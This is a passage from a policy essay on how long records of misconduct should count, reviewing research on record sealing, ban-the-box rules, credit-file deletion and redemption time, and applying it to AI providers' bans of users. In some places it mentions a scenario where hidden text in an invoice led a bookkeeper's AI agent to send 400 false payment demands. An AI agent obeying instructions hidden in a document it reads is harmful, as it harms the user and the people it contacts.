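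The replies Chien received are weak evidence about employment, because the sample is tiny and replying to an email is far from getting a job. Agan and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a field experiment in San Joaquin, where telling people about their reduced convictions didn't improve their employment. However, those people still had a visible misdemeanour, so they had less reason to feel encouraged than people with sealed records. States should still tell people when their records are sealed, because it costs little and people can't rely on a right to stay silent about an old conviction if they don't know the right exists.

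### Damage that comes early

Agan and colleagues think the main problem is that states clear records too late. They found that six years after a first misdemeanour charge, the share of people with wages was still about 6 percentage points lower, even when the case hadn't ended in a conviction. After a first felony conviction, the drop was 10 to 20 points.

The kind of work also changed after a first charge without a conviction, with fewer people working in manufacturing, finance and health care, and more working for temp agencies or in hotels and restaurants. By the time the record disappears, a person may have a gap in their CV or a string of short jobs, and a new employer can turn them down for that alone. The economists call this scarring. Scarring fits the rise in gig work, because ride-hailing companies don't ask about gaps in a CV.

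Addiction or mental illness may lead to both the arrest and the lost job, so the record itself may not be the cause, and clearing it would treat neither condition. But records do deter employers. In one field experiment that Agan and colleagues cite, employers were four percentage points less likely to call back applicants who reported a misdemeanour arrest without a conviction.

Employers also seem to mind old records less. The economists described a well-qualified candidate to 505 hiring professionals and varied the offence. For a misdemeanour drug conviction, 42% said they would hire the candidate if it was from the past three years, and 90% if it was eight to ten years old. People may be more generous in a survey than in a real hiring decision, but if the answers are roughly right, a seven-year rule hides the record at about the time most employers would have overlooked it.

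By the time a record is sealed, people may also have settled into jobs where the employer doesn't mind it, and sealing helps only those who apply to firms that do. Hjalmarsson, Lindquist and colleagues (2025) found in *Job Sorting and the Labor Market Effects of a Criminal Record* that Swedish adults with records earn about 30% less than similar adults without them, and cluster in particular firms and occupations. When a small firm hired a manager who had previously worked around more people with records, it went on to hire more of them, with no detectable effect on productivity.

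If most of the harm comes early, sparing someone a conviction should help more than clearing it years later. *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel, 2021) examines the effects of sparing first-time felony defendants a conviction. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a judge could put off a finding of guilt and dismiss the case if the defendant completed a period of supervision. A 1994 reform of the state's penal code suddenly made this less common, and in 2007 it suddenly became more common after voters rejected a plan to expand the jail. Defendants just before and just after each change were otherwise much alike, so the economists could compare them.

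Diversion roughly halved reoffending and raised quarterly employment by 53% over ten years, with the largest benefits for young Black men. These effects are much larger than the near-zero changes in Pennsylvania, but the two policies differ in more than timing. Diversion had more harm to prevent, because a felony conviction does far more damage than a dismissed charge. It can also change a defendant's punishment as well as the record. Even so, governments that want people with records to work should put more effort into avoiding unnecessary convictions and sealing dismissed cases at once.

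Early sealing also has drawbacks. It hides recent records, which are more informative to employers than old ones because the risk of reoffending falls with time. Employers who can't see records may also treat other applicants differently.

### What might hold for banned AI users

The finding about timing probably applies to any record that prospective clients can see. If an editor names the bookkeeper in a public database the week after the 400 emails, she may lose most of her clients that month. Removing her name seven years later won't bring them back, and she will have a gap to explain. The editor's decision whether to name her matters much more to her than when the name is removed.

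Few people are likely to apply to have old bans cleared, just as few apply to seal criminal records. A provider that clears bans only on request will mostly help people who are organised and know the rules. Anthropic received one appeal for roughly every 29 accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. That ratio doesn't measure unmet need, because many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones. If a ban expires on a set date and the provider notifies the user, the user doesn't have to apply.

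A provider's private ban works more like a ride-hailing app's background check than an ordinary employer's, because a single check decides whether someone gets access and her CV doesn't matter. Lifting the ban would therefore restore her access immediately, whereas sealing a conviction removes only one of several reasons an employer might reject someone. How much lifting the ban would help the bookkeeper depends on what she lost. She may hardly notice the ban if another company's agent does the same job, but it could seriously harm her business if the account held her clients' files or if providers share their ban lists.

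Other findings depend on how criminal records work. American courts publish their files, companies copy them in bulk, and a conviction can legally bar someone from a profession. Employers also fear being sued if someone they hire with a record commits a crime at work. A chatbot ban has none of these consequences by itself, and the provider may hold the only copy. Deleting that copy could remove the record more completely than sealing a conviction does, but it would help the person's employment less, because few employers would have known about the ban. Public incident reports and court rulings about AI misuse are more like criminal records because anyone can copy them.

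The reassuring crime figures from Michigan don't apply to banned AI users. They describe people with a single conviction, whom the state could observe under their real names for five years before a judge decided whether to seal the record. A provider can't observe a banned user in the same way. If it sees no misuse by the bookkeeper for five years, she may have become careful, or she may have been using another company's agent or an account in someone else's name.

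## What happens to everyone else when a record is hidden

A client who can't find out whether a bookkeeper has misused an AI agent still has to hire someone. The client may go by what is visible, such as an applicant's age, address or years in business. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means judging people by the average of the group they seem to belong to because information about the individual is missing or expensive. It doesn't require any dislike of the group. But if the hidden record predicts trouble, people who resemble those with records may lose work because of mistakes that others made.

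### A lender with two kinds of customer

Suppose 1,000 renters and 1,000 homeowners apply to a lender for loans. 400 of the renters and 100 of the homeowners have an old default on file. In both groups, people with an old default fail to repay 20% of new loans, and people without one fail to repay 5%. The lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each unpaid one, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10% and rejects anyone riskier.

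While the lender can see old defaults, it lends only to the 1,500 people with clean files. Then a new law deletes the records of those defaults, and the lender can only tell renters from homeowners. The renters' average default rate is 11%, because 20% of 400 plus 5% of 600 makes 110 bad loans per 1,000. The homeowners' average is 6.5%. The lender now accepts every homeowner and refuses every renter.

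| Applicants | Loans before deletion | Loans after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 renters with clean files | 600 | 0 | −600 |
| 400 renters with an old default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 homeowners with clean files | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 100 homeowners with an old default | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| All 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −500 |

The law helps 100 homeowners, but 600 reliable renters lose their loans. It doesn't help the renters with old defaults, who probably needed help most. The lender's profit falls from $75,000 to $35,000.

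The law works much better with slightly different numbers. If only 300 renters had an old default, the renters' average would be 9.5% and the lender would accept everyone. All 400 people with old defaults would get loans, and nobody would lose one. The lender's profit would fall from $80,000 to $40,000 unless it raised its prices.

People may also change their behaviour when a record is hidden. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) models workers who decide whether to pay for training and an employer who sees only an imperfect test of their skill. Hiding which group a worker belongs to can help both sides, hurt both, or help either one and hurt the other. The employer gains only if some people had skipped training because they expected the employer to see their group and reject them anyway. If the test is very accurate, hiding the group always leaves the employer worse off. Disadvantaged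 workers then gain if most people in the population can afford to train, and lose if few can. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether a particular rule will backfire.

### Job applications without the question

Many American states and cities have "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about convictions on job application forms. The name refers to the box that applicants tick if they have a conviction. The rules don't delete the record, and employers can still run a background check later, often after a conditional job offer.

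Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places adopted ban-the-box rules in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. Each employer received applications in pairs, one under a distinctly black name and one under a distinctly white name, and Agan and Starr randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction.

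Where the form asked about convictions, employers called back 13.4% of applicants without a conviction and 8.2% of those with one, so the question harmed people with records. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), an earlier version of the study, reports the raw callback rates at stores that removed the question.

| Applicants | Before, no conviction | Before, with a conviction | After, conviction not visible |
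|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.8% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black | 12.7% | 8.4% | 11.0% |

Afterwards, employers called back white applicants as though none of them had a record. They called back Black applicants at a rate between the earlier rates for those with and without convictions, so Black applicants with convictions did better than before and those without did worse. The pattern resembles the lending example, where homeowners with old defaults gained and renters with clean files lost.

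Agan and Starr also adjusted for changes over the same months at stores that had never asked about criminal records. With this adjustment, they estimated that white applicants' lead in callbacks grew from 7% to 43%. In the earlier version of the paper, this estimate was barely significant at the usual statistical threshold.

The employers also seem to have guessed badly, whereas the lender in the example had the right averages. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* points out that a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Yet applicants with a GED got as many callbacks as those with a diploma. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race.

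The experiment measured callbacks rather than hiring. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) notes that only 37% of the stores in it asked about convictions before the rules changed. Across all the stores, callbacks rose slightly for both black and white applicants.

### Whether anyone lost a job

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, used a monthly government survey from 2004 to 2014 to measure actual employment. They compared places that adopted ban-the-box rules at different times, focusing on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. In this group, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%, among black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men is less certain.

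Several details suggested that employers were guessing who had been in prison recently. Older black men without degrees were more likely to have a job after the rules, which would be odd if employers had simply become more hostile to black workers. The fall in employment was smaller where black people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there would have struggled to fill jobs if they turned so many applicants away. It was larger when unemployment was high and employers could be choosy.

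Later work has weakened the case considerably. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The original survey still showed a similar fall, but a much larger government survey showed no effect. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain the difference. The larger survey should have been better at detecting a fall of that size, so its finding of no effect is substantial evidence against one.

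Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the original survey data to 2019. They too found that employment fell by three to four percentage points for young black men up to 2014, but it then rose by two points, and they found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and too few people hold those jobs for so large an effect to be plausible. Laws covering private employers became common only from 2014.

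Two other researchers, Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger, found that employment rose by as much as 4% in high-crime neighbourhoods, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Black men benefited, while black women, who are less likely to have convictions, often lost opportunities. Doleac and Hansen object that different people may have moved into those neighbourhoods over the period.

The rules may also be too weak to have large effects in either direction. Rose followed about 300,000 people with criminal records in Washington State and found that Seattle's 2013 law, which covered private employers, made almost no difference to their employment or earnings. Employers could still reject applicants after a later check, and many people with records were probably already applying to firms willing to hire them.

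A Texas medical centre that stopped asking applicants about criminal records in 2014 made no more conditional offers to people with convictions than before, and slightly fewer to those convicted of drink-driving. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, suspect that managers began to give more weight to personality traits associated with such offences. Their data cover one employer and don't include race.

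The callback experiment remains good evidence that some employers use race to guess who has a record when they can't see records. But the claim that these rules put many young black men out of work now looks doubtful.

In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, law professor Zatz blames employers who stereotype applicants, not the rule that hides the record. He is right about the blame, and the stereotyping is also illegal in American hiring. But it is hard to prove, and a rejected applicant gains little from knowing who was at fault. Lawmakers who hide a record should expect some employers to guess who has one, and should fund enforcement against those who do.

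Evidence from related policies is consistent with this. According to EconoFact, black job-seekers became 7% to 16% less likely to find work when governments barred employers from checking credit histories. Doleac and Hansen cite research in which black employment rose by 7% to 30% after employers introduced drug tests, apparently because the tests let applicants disprove employers' existing assumption that they used drugs.

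### When lenders lose the information for good

Credit files offer a stronger test, because a lender usually has no later stage at which to look up what a bureau has deleted.

American law removes a bankruptcy from a person's credit report after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, calls this "market efficiency in reverse". After the removal, the former bankrupts' credit scores jumped, and they obtained more bank cards with higher limits. Later their scores fell, and they missed payments more often than the scores based on full information had predicted. The bankruptcy record was still useful to lenders after ten years.

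Musto studied people whose records disappeared, but a 2017 purge of other public records from American credit reports also shows what happened to people who had no record. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that people who lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and that their card limits rose by 6%. Among people with no record, credit moved from market segments where such records had been common to those where they had been rare. People with clean files in the first group of segments thus lost credit because lenders' models grouped them with people whose records had been removed.

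The largest test took place in Chile, where in 2012 the government made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who had owed relatively small amounts. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* reports that these people made up about two-thirds of all borrowers in default and 21% of Chile's adults.

For *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), Liberman, Neilson and colleagues had data on every bank borrower in the country, as well as the deleted records. They trained software to predict each person's risk of default, first with the records and then without. The difference between the two predictions showed whose apparent risk the deletion had raised and whose it had lowered. They then compared how much each group borrowed before and after 2012.

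People whose apparent risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, and people whose apparent risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because the second group had borrowed more to begin with. For instance, a 6.4% cut to 84% of the market outweighs an 11.8% rise in the other 16%. Neilson, Liberman and colleagues (2018) reported in an earlier draft, which had the same title as Zimmerman's summary, that people whose apparent risk rose outnumbered those whose apparent risk fell. They put the total fall at 9%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

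In Chile, hiding records most helped poorer people with short borrowing histories who had defaulted, and most hurt similar people who had never defaulted. Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* quotes Zimmerman's view that restricting information often hurts "the kinds of people you intend to help". The European judges in the SCHUFA case weighed a debtor's fresh start against the interests of lenders, but left out poor borrowers who had always paid.

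Sweden made a much smaller change, and the results were milder. It cut the time a default stayed on file from about three and a half years on average to exactly three. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) found that banks tightened their lending standards significantly, and that the borrowers whose records disappeared sooner defaulted more often. But borrowers had more access to credit on balance, and total defaults did not rise. They conclude that the shorter period may have been the better one.

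Chile deleted the small defaults of a fifth of its adults all at once, whereas Sweden removed records that were already old about six months sooner. Old records are usually less useful for predicting the future, so hiding them gives lenders less reason to suspect everyone else.

The effect on other people also depends on who can no longer see the record. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* uses tax data and credit files to examine what happened when bankruptcies were removed from American credit reports. People borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change. The hidden bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit, but not how people did at work. Hiding them from employers should therefore do little harm to other applicants, provided employers know that bankruptcies are irrelevant to how people do at work.

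### Forgetting and the incentive to behave

The studies above are mostly about how well lenders and employers can sort people. Records also affect how people behave, and forgetting them can make that behavior better or worse.

A borrower might have good loan terms worth $100 a year and a chance to gain $250 once by gambling with a lender's money. The gamble is profitable if a default counts against the borrower for two years, which costs $200, but not if it counts for three, which costs $300. A default that counts forever deters the first gamble even more strongly. But a borrower who has already defaulted has then lost the good terms for life, so a second default costs nothing more. If the record instead expires after three years, the borrower again has $300 to lose.

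In *Bankruptcy*, Elul and Gottardi (2007) model this trade-off for entrepreneurs who need a new loan for each risky project, when lenders can't see how careful an entrepreneur is or how hard they work. Forgetting defaults weakens the incentive to avoid a first one. But once a default is forgotten, the entrepreneur has a good reputation to protect again, and so more reason to work hard. Some forgetting is best overall if people care enough about the future and low effort isn't too wasteful.

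No lender in the model would forget voluntarily. Each does better by looking at the record, even when all would gain if none could, so the government has to require forgetting. If that holds outside the model, companies' voluntary promises to forget are a weak basis for a fresh start.

The Swedish data fit the model loosely. An earlier version of *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* reports that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of having the record removed. Either most of them had never been especially risky, or the clean file made them more careful, and we can't tell which from this figure.

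Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo give another reason for limits in *Memory and Markets*. In their model, sellers can become better or worse over time, and buyers leave ratings. If average quality is low and records last forever, trade eventually breaks down because a seller with a bad rating gets no customers and so can't show any improvement. Hiding some old ratings persuades buyers to take a chance on these sellers, which produces new information for everyone.

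In an earlier version of the model, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo found that the best policy is to let good ratings expire quickly and to keep bad ones for a long time, but not forever. This supports letting records of misconduct expire eventually, but not early.

### If an AI provider had to forget its bans

Evidence from hiring and lending can only suggest what would happen if a law required AI providers to erase old bans. The rest of this argument is inference, and its numbers are invented.

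Suppose a provider gets a million new accounts a year, 10,000 of them from people it once banned. Of those people, 20% would misuse the service, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. If the provider recognises and blocks all the banned users, it has 990 abusive accounts. If it has to forget them, it has 2,990, about three times as many.

The provider might then put tighter limits on every new account, such as a cap on how many emails an agent can send in its first month. It might also demand proof of identity. An identity check would make the next ban harder to escape, though it couldn't reveal a ban that the provider had erased. If the check took five minutes, the 990,000 people who had never been banned would spend 82,500 hours on it. Some have no suitable document, and others would refuse to link their passport to a service they ask about their health. The provider would also hold data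 more sensitive than the ban records it had deleted.

It could instead apply the checks only to accounts that look risky. Obvious signals include prepaid cards, temporary phone numbers, shared networks and countries where it has banned many users. People without a bank account and students on a university network would then be in the same position as the reliable renters.

The damage would probably be smaller than in lending, because a provider can watch an account from the first day and relax its limits after a few weeks of normal use, while a lender hands over the money and waits. Providers also miss some returning users, as OpenAI did with the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case, so hiding records would hurt them less than the example implies. A ban that ends also gives people a reason to wait instead of returning under a false identity, which is the only way back in for someone banned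 for life.

In version A, where the bookkeeper was reckless, erasing her ban early would therefore shift a little of its burden to new users who had done nothing wrong. In version B, where hidden text in an invoice caused the emails, erasing the ban would shift no burden to them, because it predicts nothing about how she will use an agent. Removing it would also make the provider's information more accurate.

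## How long a record should count

American port workers with certain convictions cannot get a security pass for seven years. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) knew of no analysis behind that number. They suspected that seven years had become common because five seemed too short and ten too long. Criminologists have since tried to replace such guesses by measuring how quickly the risk of a new offence falls.

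### Measuring when an old offence stops mattering

The *hazard* is the chance that someone offends in a particular year if they have not offended in any earlier year. If 800 people have gone three years without offending and 40 of them offend in the fourth, the hazard for the fourth year is 40 out of 800, or 5%. An employer looking at an old record needs this figure because the employer already knows that the applicant has not offended since.

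*Redemption time* is how long it takes for the hazard to come within a chosen tolerance of a comparison group's risk. If h(t) is the hazard t years after the offence, c(t) is the comparison group's yearly risk at the same age, and δ is the tolerance, then redemption time is the smallest t for which

`h(t) − c(t) ≤ δ`

Suppose people with a record start with an excess risk of 20 percentage points a year, and the excess halves every two years. After t years it is

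`20 × (1/2)^(t/2)`

If a record starts at 20 points and halves every two years, it counts for 10 points after two years, 5 after four and 2.5 after six. It reaches 1 point after t years, when 2^(t/2) = 20, so t = 2 × log₂(20), or about 8.6 years.

| Tolerated excess risk per year | Redemption time |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.0 years |
| 2 points | 6.6 years |
| 1 point | 8.6 years |
| 0.5 points | 10.6 years |
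| 0.1 points | 15.3 years |
| None | Never |

Each halving of the tolerance adds two years. Data can show how fast the risk falls, but somebody has to choose the tolerance, and the right choice depends on what could go wrong. A shop might accept five extra points of risk when hiring someone to stack shelves, but not when hiring someone who will have sole control of the bank account.

The hazard can fall even if nobody reforms. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 500 have a 40% chance of offending each year and 500 never offend again. In the first year 200 people offend, so the hazard is 20%. Of the 800 who remain, only 300 have the 40% risk, and 120 of them offend in the second year, so the hazard is 15%. By the fifth year it is below 5%, because most of the risky people have offended and left the group. An employer needn't care whether the hazard fell through reform or through this sorting, but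 sorting works only if someone notices the new offences.

### What the studies found

Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2006), in *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, used police records on 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958. The risk of offending for those with an earlier arrest fell quickly towards the risk for those without one. After five years the gap was small but still statistically significant, and it kept shrinking. According to a summary of the study by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, titled *Megan Kurlychek*, the two risks became similar after six or seven years but never matched. The researchers suggested that policymakers consider dropping the label "offender" after enough time. Their data covered only one sex, city and birth year, and they called for longer follow-up.

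Blumstein and Nakamura had a much larger sample. New York State gave them the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980, so they could look for new arrests over more than two decades. They focused on people aged 16, 18 or 20 at that arrest and made two comparisons.

They first asked when the risk of a new arrest fell to the level of the general population of the same age.

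| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The general population is a lenient standard, because it includes people with recent arrests. At the times in the table, the yearly chance of a new arrest was still around 10%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Blumstein and Nakamura counted people with a new arrest in the group with records, but arrests per person in the general population. Someone arrested five times in a year therefore counted five times in the general figure, which raises it and makes the redemption times look shorter.

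The second comparison group was people with no arrest, which is closer to the choice an employer makes between two applicants. People counted as redeemed once their risk of arrest was within a set tolerance of that group's. With a tolerance of five percentage points, this took 4.8 years for 18-year-olds first arrested for a property crime and 8.0 years for those first arrested for violence. But people with no arrest had a yearly risk below 3% even at 16, when it was highest, so someone could meet the five-point standard while being more than two and a half times as likely to be arrested. With stricter tolerances, the wait could be as long as 25 years, and the two groups' risks were still not equal after 20 years.

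Some of the groups were small, and the one first arrested at 20 for aggravated assault had only 169 people. Blumstein and Nakamura could not see arrests in other states, which makes their estimated times too short, but their data also left out people with sealed arrests, which probably makes the times too long. They also counted arrests, many of which never led to a conviction. Later estimates from other states and years were reasonably similar.

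The number of convictions on a record affects how long it should count more than the type of crime does. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011), in *The Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, followed people convicted in the Netherlands. Young first offenders took about ten years to resemble people without a conviction, and older first offenders took much less. Some people with many convictions never did. Denver, in *Evaluating the Impact of “Old” Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines*, puts the average across this research at seven to ten years.

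In *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue for replacing fixed periods with a fresh calculation of each person's risk. Under their *reset principle*, a background check should estimate risk on the day of the check, not on the day of the last conviction or release. A score from the day of conviction can't reflect the clean years that followed, which are the best evidence about the person now.

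One model that follows the principle was built from the convictions of more than a million people in North Carolina. Most people with a conviction never had a second one. After enough time without a new conviction, even people who started in the highest-risk group looked much like those who started in the lowest. This doesn't contradict the Dutch finding about extensive records, because the Dutch study compared people with convictions to people without any, while the North Carolina study compared people with convictions to each other.

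RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) reports that about 75% of people in North Carolina with a first conviction were not convicted again within ten years. Studies of released prisoners usually find much higher reoffending rates, partly because people who return to prison repeatedly make up a large share of those released in any year. According to the same brief, the best predictors of new offences are the time since the last conviction, the person's age and the number of convictions. Once an employer knows those three things, the type of crime adds little to the prediction.

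Bushway and colleagues warn that their model will reproduce any racial bias in policing and the courts because it learns from police and court records. In *Safe to Hire* (2026), Chase, Bushway and colleagues built a model on wider data, using records from seven states between 1992 and 2021. It did better than some existing approaches, but problems of fairness and practical use remained.

Employers can also set a standard that ordinary applicants would fail. Dewitt, Bushway and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Redeemed Compared to Whom* that the usual standards of acceptable risk were too strict for new employees with or without criminal records.

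The reset principle has an awkward consequence for privacy, which the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* mentions in its commentary. Showing that a person has stayed clean for ten years requires a way to check those years. A person can't both have the old record destroyed and use the clean period since then to prove a change. The principle also counts against Anthropic's practice of keeping safety scores for up to seven years, because a score from the day of a flagged chat only becomes more out of date.

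### Clocks already in use

In England and Wales, most convictions eventually become *spent*, which means the person can leave them out of most applications for jobs, insurance and housing. How long this takes depends on the sentence. According to the government's *Rehabilitation Periods*, a fine is spent 12 months after conviction. A prison sentence of up to a year is spent 12 months after it ends, a sentence of one to four years is spent four years after it ends, and most longer ones are spent after seven. Most of these periods are half as long for people who were under 18 when convicted. A compensation order is spent on the day the offender finishes paying it.

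If someone is convicted again before an earlier conviction is spent, both convictions usually stay unspent until the later of their two end dates. Once a conviction is spent, it stays spent even if the person reoffends. In one official example, a man was sentenced to three months in prison for fraud in May 2015. That conviction was spent in August 2016, so when a court fined him for another offence in February 2017, a basic check showed only the fine.

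According to the *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, police can see recordable offences until the person is 100, even when the conviction is spent, and applicants for some sensitive jobs may still have to disclose spent convictions. On 12 November 2026 the government proposed ending lifelong disclosure of some childhood convictions, though not those for serious violent or sexual crimes. The Ministry of Justice's *New proposals to stop childhood crimes closing doors for life* (2026) argues that young people have a greater capacity to change. In the New York figures, however, the youngest offenders took the longest to reach the general population's risk. Even so, the 16-year-old robbers reached it in eight and a half years, far less than a lifetime.

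American time limits on credit and background reports run from the event, regardless of what the person does afterward. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a debt in collection can stay on a report for seven years. This period begins 180 days after the start of the missed payments that led to the collection, so the entry can remain for about seven and a half years after those payments were first missed. Selling the debt doesn't restart this period. An arrest can stay on a report for seven years from its entry in the record, or until the deadline for legal action has passed, if that is later.

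Congress has both shortened and lengthened these periods. In 1978 it cut the limit for bankruptcies from 14 years to 10. Criminal convictions had a seven-year limit until 1998, when Congress removed it, and federal law now lets companies report a conviction forever. The change must reflect a different view of what employers are entitled to know, since people are no more likely to reoffend after 20 clean years than they were in 1997.

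Large online platforms count violations for much shorter periods. Under YouTube's 2025 rules, a first violation usually brought only a warning. Later violations brought strikes that expired after 90 days, and three strikes within that period closed the channel. YouTube could also close a channel at once for severe abuse. Closure had no end date until October 2025, when YouTube began letting some people apply for a new channel after a year. People it had removed for copyright infringement, among others, could not apply.

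| | Spent convictions (England and Wales) | Old debts and arrests (US reports) | YouTube strikes (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The conviction, or the end of a prison sentence | The missed payments, plus 180 days, or the entry of the arrest | The strike |
| What resets or extends it | A new conviction before the old one is spent | Nothing the person does later; each entry has its own clock | Nothing, but three strikes at once close the channel |
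| What it excludes | Life sentences, and terms over four years for serious violent, sexual or terrorist offences | Convictions, and reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more or jobs paying $75,000 or more | Severe abuse |
| Whether expiry is automatic | Yes, unless an order has no end date | Yes | Yes for strikes; after closure, the person must apply |

Only the English rules make how long a record counts depend much on whether the person stays out of trouble, as the research suggests it should. Even so, the English periods don't match measured risk. A fine stops counting after twelve months, which is much shorter than any redemption time in the New York study, though most people who are fined have probably done something less serious than robbery. Parliament weighed the person's need for work as well as the risk to others.

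### What the Digital Services Act requires

The suspension rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply only to *online platforms*, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. Article 23 requires a platform to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for "a reasonable period of time". The platform must consider how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also publish its policy, including how long suspensions last. The DSA does not specify a number of days, and its preamble allows stricter measures for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse.

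If a platform suspends or closes a user's account for illegal content or for breaking its terms, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software. The user can then go to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small and very small companies are mostly exempt.

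These rules would have helped many wrongly banned users, but they probably don't cover private conversations with a chatbot, because those aren't shared with the public. They might cover public parts of an AI service, such as a gallery where users publish their own custom assistants. Any service that stores users' content has a separate duty to give reasons for a suspension, and that may well include a chat service that saves conversations.

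On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission classed it as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to the search function, whose 159.1 million users in the EU are only some of ChatGPT's users there. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, pay for independent audits, give access to data and publish reports.

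None of this gives a banned user a warning, an end date or a complaint procedure, because Articles 20 and 23 cover platforms, not search engines. Auditors could in theory criticise how OpenAI bans people if they treated wrongful bans as a risk to users' rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervision.

### What banned AI users can do

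Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let people appeal a ban. None appears to promise an end date for a ban for misuse, and their published retention periods don't set one either.

An appeal is for people who think the provider made a mistake, such as the bookkeeper in version B, where hidden text in an invoice caused the emails. In version A she was reckless and the ban was correct, so an honest appeal should fail, whether she makes it on the first day or ten years later. She needs a separate rule, such as an expiry date, for ending bans that were correct when the provider imposed them.

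No published study appears to measure how often banned AI users misuse a service again, so the hazard and the redemption time for AI misuse are unknown. The figures for robbery and burglary are no substitute. They come mostly from teenagers, whose risk falls partly because they grow up, and a professional spammer's risk may not fall with age.

To test how long a ban should last, a provider could take several thousand people it had banned for minor violations, randomly assign them to return after six, 12 or 24 months, and count new violations in each group. People would need to check the flags, and the study would miss some users who came back early under other names. The results would still be far better than the present evidence, and waiting for a perfect study would leave every ban permanent in the meantime.

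### Two clocks for the bookkeeper

Suppose the provider bans the bookkeeper in version A on 10 March 2026, and the last customer gets a refund on 1 June.

If the provider used time limits like those in English law, it might treat the episode as a fine together with a compensation order. The ban would end when both conditions were met, on 10 March 2027. If one customer had to wait until August 2027 for a refund, the ban would last until then. If the banned user broke the rules again in January 2027 through another account, and that violation carried its own 12-month period, both violations would count until January 2028.

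Under a strike system like YouTube's, her first violation might bring only a warning. If the provider skipped the warning and gave her a strike, it would expire on 8 June 2026, whether or not the customers had their money back. The provider could count the episode as one careless instruction and give her one strike, or count it as 400 false demands and close her account that afternoon. One strike is fairer to someone who made one bad decision, but the provider should consider the 400 victims when it decides how serious the strike is.

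The English rule for when a record stops counting suits her better because it makes repayment a condition and takes later conduct into account. Its weakness is that a year without misconduct proves little if the user was banned.

The provider could give her access back in stages instead. She could have the ordinary chatbot again within weeks, because it can't email anyone. After the refunds, she could use the agent with the approval step locked on and a limit of, say, 20 emails a day. These limits would end in March 2027 if nothing went wrong. The provider would then see how she did the thing it was worried about, which is better evidence than any score from the day of the ban. It could keep a short internal note for longer, in case of a second episode. Any public notice should be removed when the ban ends, as the EU's highest court required for the names of banned athletes.

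In version B, none of these time limits should apply. The ban should end on the day the provider accepts that the invoice caused the emails. If that takes until September, the provider owes her an apology for the delay.

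## Records of AI agents and AI incidents

The GDPR protects people, so a program has no right to have its past erased. A developer may keep a list of everything a model has done wrong for as long as it likes, provided the list doesn't identify anyone. But many agents work for one person, and a record of such an agent can identify that person. If a public page listed 400 false payment demands by the bookkeeper's agent, any client who knew the agent was hers would learn as much as if the page named her.

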